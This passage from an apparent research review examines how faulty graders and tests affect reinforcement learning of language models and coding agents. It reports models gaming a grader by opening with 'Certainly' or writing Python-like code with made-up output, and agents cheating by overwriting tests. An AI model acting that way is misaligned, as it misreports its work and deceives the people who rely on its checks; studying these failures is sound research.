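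Random errors mostly delayed learning. One built-in fault made the grader accept any answer containing the word "Certainly". The larger model learned to begin with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model had learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output.

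Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how often the model used a phrase before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. The initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. When they changed the grader to accept answers close to the correct one, accepting errors on only one side did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it let through fewer wrong answers at the start.

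Zhang's errors were persistent too, but the model didn't collapse, probably because none of them earned a reward on every problem, as the word "python" did. Ignoring negative numbers, for example, helps only on tasks whose tests leave them out. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction and count Zhang's result among errors that a model can't learn to exploit.

### Larger models and longer tasks

That explanation may not hold for a coding agent. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions. An agent that can edit files may find a trick that works on many tasks, such as overwriting the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with six models that were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. When the models were later rewarded for passing tests, two began cheating within 100 training steps and their real performance collapsed.

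Training data for larger models contains wrong fixes. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes that had passed the tests in 5,016 recorded runs from SWE-smith, which was used to train a coding agent with 32 billion parameters. A sample of 384 from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces contained 9 more. Models judged which fixes were wrong, but for 299 of the 333, Rajan also has a new test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails. These results don't show how much the wrong fixes affected the trained models.

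One anonymous study suggests a larger effect. According to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), which cites the study, making half of the training checks too permissive cut real performance by 7 points. The figure is second-hand, but it is a reason not to assume Zhang's result holds for every weak check.

Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training experiments on errors in how agent tasks are checked. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026) comes closer. It reports that agents trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on held-out benchmarks. But the audit mainly dealt with tests that reject correct fixes, which it found in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, so the gain doesn't show how harmful it is to train on tests that accept wrong fixes.
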